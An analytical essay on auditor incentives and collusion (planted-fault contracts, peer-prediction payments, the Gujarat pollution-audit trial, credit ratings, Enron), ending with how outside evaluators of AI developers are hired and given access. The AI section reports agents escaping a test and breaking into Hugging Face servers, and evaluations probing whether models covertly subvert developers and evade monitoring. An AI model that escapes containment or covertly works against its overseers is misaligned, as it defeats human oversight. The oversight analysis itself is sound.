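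Suppose twenty of a hundred firms have a fault, and an audit costs 10 and brings in a fine of 100 if it finds one. If all twenty admit their fault to the principal in return for a lower fine, auditing the other eighty would cost money and bring in no fines, so the principal stops auditing. Firms then have no reason to admit a fault.

Now suppose the firms talk to a mediator. The mediator puts every firm that claims to be sound on standard terms, which allow the principal to audit. Of the twenty firms that admit a fault, it offers eleven a settlement of 60 and puts the other nine on standard terms too. The principal then faces 89 firms on standard terms, nine of them faulty, so an audit brings in 10.1 on average, just enough to justify its cost. A faulty firm pays 78 on average if it admits the fault and 100 if it denies it.

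Some firms that confess still pay the full fine, which would be awkward to explain in public. Pollrich suggests that negotiated rulemaking, in which regulator and industry work out rules together, can serve as the mediator. The auditor in this model is always honest, so mediation keeps the principal auditing but doesn't protect the auditor from bribes. Mediation could still help with back-checks. If the mediator sometimes sends the second auditor to a firm where the first has already proved a fault, the principal still has a reason to pay for the visit, and the mediator knows what the second auditor should find.

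### Planting a fault

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, bases a contract on questions whose answers the principal already knows. Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check the till against the bills every night. Bob won't bother to count if he earns a flat wage, and he will report a mismatch every night if doing so earns him a bonus. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't.

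In general, if the work costs c and the principal plants a fault with probability p, it pays c/p for reporting a planted fault and c/(1 − p) for a clean report when it planted nothing. With work costing 8 and a plant in one audit out of ten:

| | Auditor reports no fault | Auditor reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Principal planted nothing | 8.89 | 0 |
| Principal planted a fault | 0 | 80 |

An auditor who doesn't investigate earns 8 on average, whichever answer it gives. One who investigates always gives the right answer and earns 16, but spends 8 on the work, so it also nets 8. Slightly higher payments therefore make investigating the better choice. The principal only has to check whether a finding matches what the principal did, not whether it is true.

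Rahman lists many arrangements similar to this contract. The American airport security agency superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens. Police departments have left wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images of known quality.

Bob's contract works unchanged only if there are no real faults. An auditor who finds one in a firm where the principal planted nothing would lose 8.89 by reporting it. One solution is to make the auditor say exactly where the fault is. A blind guess will then almost never find the planted fault, so the principal can pay 80 for locating it and nothing for anything else. This covers the 8 that the work costs, at half the average cost to the principal. The auditor also has no reason to leave out real faults or invent false ones, whereas a bonus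 for every reported fault would give it a reason to invent them.

Bribery is harder to stop, and how well planted faults deter it depends on whether the firm can recognise them. If it can't, and a hundred audits contain ten planted faults and twenty real ones, any fault the auditor finds has a one in three chance of being planted. The auditor's silence is then worth 67 to the firm on average, because hiding a planted fault saves it nothing. By staying silent, the auditor risks the 80 plus any penalty for missing a planted fault. With a penalty of 120, it has 200 at risk and loses 67 on average, which offsets the largest bribe the firm would pay. But a firm that knows its own faults can tell the auditor which ones to leave out. Planted faults then ensure that the auditor looks for faults, but don't stop it from taking a bribe to hide the real ones.

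The secret can also leak. In Rahman's formal model, the principal occasionally tells a worker, Friday, to shirk, and pays the monitor, Robinson, for noticing. If Friday tells Robinson about the instruction, Robinson can collect the payment without looking. Rahman sets payments that give Friday no reason to share the secret for free, but finds that nothing can stop Robinson from buying it when only these two people are involved. In the example, the secret is worth 8 per audit to Robinson, the cost of the work it saves. Adding a second worker makes a collusion-proof contract possible. Anyone planting a fault in a firm's plant or software, or training one into an AI model, needs at least one insider, who could leak the secret in the same way.

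Frequent plants also cause disruption, because each one means something really is wrong for a while. Rahman suggests using a harmless secret sign where possible, such as having Friday change the colour of his socks. Rarer plants cause less disruption but require larger payments. If one audit in a thousand contained a plant, the reward for finding it would be 8,000.

### Paying auditors to agree

A principal who can't plant faults may still be able to compare several opinions. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) uses the example of customers who rate a plumber. Four plumbers in five are good. Good plumbers do good work 90% of the time, and bad ones do good work 15% of the time. A customer who got good work estimates an 87% chance that the next customer will too, while a customer who got bad work estimates a 39% chance that the next customer will get good work.

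The website pays for a rating only if it matches another customer's. A match on "good" pays 1.54 and a match on "bad" pays 2.62. If the other customer is honest, a customer who got good work expects 1.34 from reporting "good" and 0.34 from reporting "bad". A customer who got bad work expects 1.60 from reporting "bad" and 0.60 from reporting "good". In both cases the expected payment is 1 higher for an honest rating, even though nobody has checked the plumbing.

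Customers can also agree without being honest. If they all always say "bad", each gets 2.62, nearly twice the honest average of 1.40. Jurca and Faltings therefore compare each rating with at least four others and pay most when all but one of them match, because even a good plumber sometimes does a bad job, which makes unanimous ratings suspicious.

A simple scheme of this kind, with five customers, pays 6 for "good" if exactly three of the other four say "good", and 4 for "bad" if exactly one of them says "good". Each customer still does best by reporting honestly if the others do, and earns 1.51 on average, while unanimous ratings earn nothing. But five customers who plan together can have four say "good" and one say "bad". The four then collect 24 in total, or 4.80 per customer if all five share it equally.

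Whether such payments can withstand collusion depends on how many people collude, whether they can agree to tell different lies, and whether they can share the proceeds. Jurca and Faltings use a computer to search for payments that work under each combination of these conditions. No payments work when everyone colludes and can share money, as when one person controls every account. Auditors with a common client are close to this case, because the client can coordinate their reports and pay them all.

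The firm may also shape what the auditors see. Cont recounts, from Dalton's study of American plants, that safety inspectors telephoned before a visit so that they wouldn't see conditions they would have to report. *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure* (Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2025) models a "source" that knows the truth and can distort what several observers measure. Payments can make strict truth-telling stable only if the source is "identifiable", meaning that two different truths can never produce the same pattern of measurements. If a faulty firm can make its test results look exactly like those of a sound one, no payment to its auditors can make strict truth-telling stable.

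One example is a computer that has to prove where it is. Observers estimate its distance from how quickly it replies. It can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so it can seem farther away than it is but never nearer. The observers can establish its location only if it is certain to be inside the area they enclose, where moving away from one observer means moving towards another. An audit designer could likewise look for tests that a firm can fail on purpose but can't pass by cheating.

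Milionis and colleagues find that truthful reporting becomes the only stable outcome if there is some chance that one observer is unconditionally honest, for instance because the principal runs it. This keeps separate observers from settling on a shared lie, but it doesn't solve the problem of a source that also controls observers. In that case, they find that generally no scheme resists collusion. They conclude that the remedy has to come from outside the payment scheme, such as limits on who may act as an observer.

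## Taking the choice and payment of auditors away from the firm

A rule can also bar a firm from choosing or paying its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues tested such a rule with the pollution regulator in Gujarat. When they published their results in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly in every market they knew of.

### The old terms and the new ones

Under the old system, each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent its report to both the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could take on at most 15 plants a year. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, but it barely reviewed the reports. Manufacturers went to court to have the audits abolished, complaining that nobody acted on them. They lost in 2010, and the court ordered that the data must not "collect dust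 in the archives of the office", as quoted in a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, in Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new terms in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed on the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
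2. A central pool paid the auditor 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, whatever it reported. Plants on the old terms paid about 24,000 on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

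The colleges were well suited to do the back-checks. They had experience taking such samples, and their certificates covered a more polluting class of plant, so they would never compete for the clients of the auditors they were checking.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely they vary. For example, one water pollutant had a limit of 30 milligrams per litre, but the back-checks averaged 191 with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 30 for an average plant would score −0.79 on that pollutant. The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then took the mean of the two averages as the final score.

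Unlike a bounty, this scheme pays auditors for matching a second measurement, so they gain nothing by inventing a violation. But because positive and negative errors cancel out in the average, an auditor could understate a serious water violation and offset it by overstating something harmless. Averaging the size of the errors would prevent this, but it would also penalise honest auditors whenever a plant's pollution changed between the two visits.

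### Collusion visible in the data

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys, which had a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors on the old terms reported 93% of plants as within the limit. They reported 73% of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, a pile-up just below a threshold that is known as bunching.

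Readings can bunch just under the limit without anyone lying. A plant that wants to spend as little as possible on filters might aim for just under the limit, or industry might have persuaded the regulator to set a limit that most plants could just meet. In both cases, a second measurement would find the same bunching, but the back-checks found only 19% of plants in the band and 59% above the limit. So roughly three in four of the auditors' readings in the band didn't belong there, though we can't tell from the pattern which ones.

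| | Plant chose its auditor | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement, all pollutants (standard deviations) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor bribed to flatter a plant has no reason to make a clean one look borderline. It seems more likely that the auditor skipped the reading and wrote down a number that wouldn't attract attention. However, an earlier draft by Duflo and colleagues reports that auditors falsified most often for the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty, which suggests they were trying to help the client. The data probably contain both shirking and collusion, and bunching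 can't distinguish between them.

Back-checks can also measure the accuracy of individual auditors. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared 17 audit firms that were chosen and paid by the firms they audited. Fifteen understated pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, and the worst by about 1.5 standard deviations. The other two were close to accurate.

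Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checkers were, so a plant could run its filters for the auditor and switch them off afterwards, making an honest auditor's readings look false. This might explain part of the gap between the auditors' readings and the back-checkers'. It can't easily explain why the gap shrank under the new terms, because those plants also knew the auditor's dates and had more reason to run their filters just for the visit.

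A principal with no back-checks can still look for bunching if it has many numerical reports and a threshold that matters. Auditors who know about this test can evade it by spreading their invented readings more naturally, but unannounced second measurements are much harder to evade.

### What changed at the plants

Under the new terms, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%.

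Most of this reduction was in water pollution, although the case study describes it as a reduction in both air and water pollutants. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

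The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The worst polluters were the ones that cleaned up. This may be because plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in less than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit.

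In the first year, 30% of plants on the new terms and 26% of the others submitted no audit report. On the old terms, the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to file. Honest auditors make not filing more tempting, so the principal has to punish missing reports at least as heavily as bad ones. Gujarat's rules threatened non-filers with closure, but some plants claimed that the audit requirement didn't apply to them.

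Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of lower pollution was $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out part of what plants spent on cleaning up.

### Which parts of the package mattered

Every plant on the new terms got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The trial therefore can't show what random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone.

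Each of these changes would probably do little on its own. If plants still choose their auditors, a back-checked auditor still wants a reputation for leniency. If the auditor is assigned but the fee is too low, it will skip the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and do no more work, or hand part of it back to the plant. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

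The timing of the accuracy pay provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants on the new terms fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Reports from the other plants showed no such jump. But the researchers introduced accuracy pay for all the assigned auditors at once, and they used the first year's readings to show each auditor how the scoring worked. Auditors may have reacted partly to seeing how closely the colleges had checked them.

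Back-checks may also have an effect of their own, though the evidence for this is weaker. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked some plants on the old terms. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked in this way then reported more accurately at other plants on the old terms, presumably because they realised that those plants could be back-checked too.

In the trial's second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked on both sets of terms, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned it to than at plants that had hired it. So the improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme, or from the extra income making auditors more honest in general.

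The higher fee probably didn't give auditors much more to lose, either. It was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but taking and analysing the samples cost about 26,000 more than skipping them, so the average auditor who switched from inventing readings to measuring them would have been slightly worse off before any accuracy bonus.

These sums are small compared with what a collusion-proof contract would require. The gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees per audit, about $350, and a plant facing disconnection would surely pay more than that. False reports fell sharply anyway. One reason may be that many auditors had been shirking, which costs less to fix than bribery. Another may be that plants had little to gain from hiding most violations, because the regulator rarely punished them severely. A plant may also find it hard to bribe an auditor it doesn't know and can't hire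 again. But the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### From the trial to a general rule

The regulator's leadership approved the reform in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study. Software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the officials can influence who audits which plant.

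The statewide scheme differs from the one in the trial. J-PAL says plants pay a fixed cost for the audit, while the researchers' report to the US National Science Foundation, as reposted by Grantome, describes central payment. If plants pay directly, they can't bargain over the price, but they could still pressure an auditor by paying late. 3ie lists random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors among the new rules, but not pay for accuracy, which has the best separate evidence behind it.

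India issued national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains that a designated agency certifies and oversees private auditors, and Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) adds that they are assigned at random. The rules supplement government inspections but don't replace them, according to the *Corporate Affairs Bulletin* (2025). Much will depend on the fee, because if it doesn't cover the cost of taking readings, a randomly assigned auditor has as much reason to invent them as one chosen by the plant. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

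A regulator could instead send its own inspectors more often. The same researchers tested this in Gujarat alongside the audit reform. In their report to the National Science Foundation, they described it as a costly way to reduce pollution, because the regulator has to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up. Gujarat has also installed devices that send live particulate readings from plants to the regulator. Auditors therefore can't misreport those emissions, but someone still has to make sure that plants don't tamper with the devices.

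### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and in most of the market the borrower pays for the rating. The agencies' worst failure involved collateralised debt obligations, which are investments that bundle many debts together. Between 2005 and 2007, Standard & Poor's gave many of them its top rating, AAA. By mid-2009, 80% of these had fallen below investment grade, the cutoff between relatively safe and speculative debt.

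Agencies that honestly misjudged the housing market would have made similar mistakes, so bad forecasts don't necessarily show corruption. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that point more directly to the conflict of interest. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged these investments more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors, and found that the two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the borrower-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

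Strobl and Xia's comparison is another way to detect collusion without a confession. It needs only two raters paid by different parties and some idea of how much each client is worth to them, with no threshold or second measurement. Neither rater has to be right, because honest errors should have little to do with a client's value. A gap between their ratings that grows with the money at stake is therefore suspicious.

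In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the rating agencies to agree that borrowers would pay for ratings upfront. This addresses one form of shopping, in which a borrower collects preliminary opinions and pays only for the one it likes. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro find in a theoretical paper that competition between agencies encourages such shopping, and that inflated ratings are especially likely when part of the payment comes after the rating. But paying upfront doesn't stop a borrower from going to a more generous agency next time. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the crisis, restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rate, but it still let borrowers choose the agency.

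### Company accounts after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as for auditing its accounts. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in many industries, many observers think these fees and the fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounting that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. An auditor has more reason to keep quiet if it might lose a large consulting contract as well as a small audit fee.

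American companies still choose and pay their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit board, the PCAOB, that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also limited the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and required the lead partner on each audit to rotate. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the markets regulator, wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this.

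The evidence on these reforms is mixed. A 2014 study by Causholli and colleagues, cited by Raji and colleagues, found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy other services from the auditor in future. This suggests that the prospect of later work matters as well as existing work, and a ban covering only the period of the audit would not remove that prospect. Another study in the review found no such loss of quality in expert reports written for companies facing a takeover, so selling other services doesn't always corrupt the result.

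The evidence for rotating partners is modest. One study found few benefits overall, but it did find more corrections to published accounts in the two years after a change of partner. This may mean that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed or ignored.

More encouragingly, auditors that the PCAOB inspects produce better audits than those it isn't allowed to inspect, who mostly audit foreign companies listed in America. As with Gujarat's back-checks, an outsider re-examines the auditor's work. But inspection wasn't randomly assigned, and differences between countries might explain some of the gap. Still, the comparison suggests that inspections can improve audits even when the company still picks the auditor, which the Gujarat trial couldn't test.

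| System | Who chooses the auditor or agency | How it gets paid |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old terms | The plant | By the plant, at a negotiated price |
| Gujarat, trial | A random draw | From a central pool, at a fixed fee and later by accuracy |
| American company accounts since 2002 | The company | By the company, with limits on other services |
| Credit ratings after the 2008 agreement | The borrower | By the borrower, upfront |

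### The case for letting firms choose

Defenders of firm-paid auditing argue that an auditor's main asset is its reputation. An honest firm has no use for a report from an auditor known to lie, they say, so the most reputable auditors should attract honest firms and charge more.

Evidence from Gujarat gives some support for this. Among the 17 auditors on the old terms, those at the 75th percentile of accuracy were paid 12% more per audit than those at the 25th, though with so few auditors this could be chance. Plants with auditors at the 75th percentile also faced 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders. This held even after the researchers accounted for how much pollution the regulator had previously found at each plant. Duflo and colleagues think that clean plants hire accurate auditors to signal to the regulator that they will comply, while dirty plants hire lenient ones.

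Reputation supported a few accurate auditors, but most auditors still understated pollution because most plants wanted them to. According to the researchers' 2012 draft, many of the auditors with the best reputations had also scaled back or given up auditing to concentrate on environmental consulting, where a good reputation was apparently worth more. Plants with accurate auditors received fewer penalties even where the researchers had assigned the auditors at random, which suggests that the regulator may have gone easier on plants whose auditor it trusted. If so, a trusted auditor could sell that influence to plants.

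Reputation might work better where a few large auditors dominate, since each has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept this in principle but note that, without oversight, reports were still unreliable in very concentrated markets in the United States.

Who pays auditors matters even when the law penalizes false reports. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certificates for false reports under both the old and the new terms, yet under the old terms 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance. Severe penalties, including fines and lawsuits, do little if nobody checks the reports.

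Expertise is a stronger argument for letting firms choose their auditors. An auditor needs time to understand a complicated business, and a firm may find one with the right skills more reliably than random assignment would. But in nearly 17,000 supplier audits cited by Raji and colleagues, monitors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the principal could assign auditors for several years at a time where learning a client's books is expensive. For audits of AI systems, Raji and colleagues also favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or a central fund pay it.

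Random assignment also gives bad auditors as much work as good ones. In the trial, the researchers allocated plants by each auditor's number of certified teams, regardless of its accuracy. A principal could instead draw only from auditors qualified for the job and give those with better back-check scores a higher chance of selection. Accurate auditors would then get more work, as the defenders of reputation want, but the principal, rather than the audited firm, would give it to them.

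## How the evaluators of AI developers are hired, paid and given access

In late 2026, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, known as developers, still chose their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before the trial. The developer is the firm and the outside evaluator is the auditor, but it is less obvious who the principal is. The public and governments rely on what evaluators report but have no contract with them. The developer signs the agreement with the evaluator, negotiates the terms and decides whether to renew it.

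Some evaluations measure what a model can do, others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and others assess a developer's safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Developers also run such tests themselves, but outside evaluators add specialist knowledge and different ideas about where to look for problems.

Most of the current arrangements are a few months old. In July, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

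### What the accord and other rules ask for

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and NPR reports that it signalled no government regulation for now.

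CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord left open how to fund the evaluators, how much access to give them and whom they report to. According to the theory set out above, those points determine whether an audit resists collusion. A developer could choose a lenient evaluator, pay it, read its report first and still claim to have kept the pledge.

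Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access. For a minor update, that might mean querying the finished model with very little background information. At the other extreme, it could mean access to the model's internals and comprehensive documentation. Two developers could therefore both claim to follow the code while giving their evaluators very different chances of finding a fault.

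AI audits are also the subject of state bills, including SB 315 in Illinois and SB 813 and AB 1405 in California. Anyone working under such a bill should check who appoints the auditor, what else the auditor may accept from the developer, and who receives the unedited report. Calling an auditor "independent" doesn't answer these questions. Gujarat's auditors were separate companies from the firms they audited, and many of them reported falsely.

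In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can order a developer to hand over evidence, which an invited evaluator cannot do, but a lawsuit usually comes after the damage.

### Anthropic's three tiers

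Anthropic announced its terms for evaluators on 15 October. It is building a three-tier access system, and the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) was the first evaluator to reach the top tier. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

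According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on AI alignment (getting models to do what people intend). This helps because an evaluator who can only request documents has to know which ones exist.

METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has given up the right to veto these findings but can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it may say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. METR has also promised to describe "the scope, access, and other limitations of our work", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

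These terms are good by the standards of the field, though even narrow categories can cover important information. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also matter for judging a model's risks. Architecture is an example, because it partly determines whether a model reasons in text that people can read, which affects whether anyone can monitor the model.

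In the first tier, which is the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

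A developer with a right of approval can block an unfavourable report without bribing anybody. If a hundred first-tier reviews take place and the developer blocks the twenty that find a fault, the public reads eighty favourable reports, all of them honest. Readers could notice the missing reports only if they knew how many reviews had started. Anthropic announced the SecureBio review while it was under way, so in that case people would notice if no report appeared.

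Anthropic compared the METR arrangement to the way regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The two are similar in the desks and laptops provided, but a bank's inspectors answer to the regulator that put them there, and the bank can't replace them with inspectors it prefers. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and wrote the tiers. The terms were also negotiated. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. A source said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

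### OpenAI's pilot and its November agreements

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

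OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Their assignments differ a good deal:

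| Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the system that monitors models |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to help find and fix problems |

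Goodfire's work is the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the work looks a lot like contract work. If OpenAI is the party that relies on the findings, it has little reason to pay for false ones, but the public shouldn't count the work as an independent check.

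METR has more freedom within its assignment. It sets its own priorities for searching the training run and can design its own experiments, subject to the agreed access and safety arrangements. But the first phase covers only that run.

Apollo published its terms in the most detail. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess.

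OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may hold hard evidence, but if that evidence is removed, readers have only soft evidence. Apollo's independence matters more when readers can't check the evidence themselves.

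Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it establishes the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm them, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Disclosing a refusal is useful, but it reveals less the more often OpenAI also refuses to confirm harmless information, and nothing if OpenAI refuses every time.

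### How far the access falls short

Altman had promised evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI presented the November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz points out that it didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, but says they don't meet that pledge.

The main complaint is about Apollo's access to OpenAI's employees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial.

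Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews are important because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

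OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Both points are fair but limited. Companies also worry, with reason, that evaluators could carry proprietary information to competitors.

Even so, the rule about unlisted employees is a serious weakness. Random investigations, discussed earlier, protect whistle-blowers by making it hard for the firm to tell who talked. Under this rule, the evaluator has to tell the firm about the contact before the employee has said much, so an employee who fears retaliation will probably not approach the evaluator.

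### Who hires, who can stop, and who reads first

The developer selects the evaluator in all of these arrangements. It may be choosing in good faith, because few organisations can do the work, and METR and Apollo would be on most people's lists. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's selection "four good picks". But an evaluator that hopes to be invited again knows that the developer makes that decision.

The developer also decides how long the work continues. Apollo's pilot ends after four months, and OpenAI can decline another. Evaluators have employee-level access at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic consents. An evaluator has some power too, because it can quit, and a public resignation would embarrass the developer. But neither company has let a regulator or another outsider decide when the work ends.

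The terms differ most in what happens to the text:

| Arrangement | Who decides on publication | What the developer can remove | Can the evaluator object publicly to a removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier | Anthropic | Anything, by withholding approval | Not part of the announced terms |
| Anthropic, second tier | The evaluator | Material subject to redaction | Yes |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | METR | Narrowly defined categories | Yes |
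| OpenAI, summer pilot (METR and Redwood) | Evaluators, limited to a broad summary | Sensitive information | No independent disclosure of removals |
| OpenAI, November (Apollo) | Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence | Yes, it can explain the effect |

Apollo's November terms are clearly better than those of the summer pilot, because readers who know that something is missing can ask about it, and the evaluator's ability to complain about deletions discourages them. However, the unedited text still goes to the audited firm and not to the people who rely on the audit.

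METR used a similar procedure with several developers at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how the developer used and monitored AI. METR prepared a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Covering several companies together helps guard against collusion because METR, at least, can notice when one developer blocks a fact that its competitors allow METR to publish.

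### Evaluators that take fees and evaluators that don't

Some evaluators sell their services to the developers they test. LMArena runs a public site where people compare the answers of different models. It also sells evaluations to AI companies and other businesses, and lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. LMArena (2026) announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Its annualised sales passed $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after it launched its first commercial product.

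Vals AI, a smaller evaluator, tests models on practical tasks in fields such as law, finance and software. It keeps the tasks secret so that developers can't train on the answers. Developers pay for the tests. According to Inc. Russia, one of Vals's founders compares this to a student paying the College Board to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Inc. Russia also reports that Vals raised $40 million.

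The SAT is only partly comparable. A student can't switch to a more lenient exam board that universities trust just as much, and no single student provides much of the College Board's income. An AI evaluator may have only a few large customers. If one of them provides a third of its revenue, the evaluator risks losing far more than one fee by giving that customer a disappointing score.

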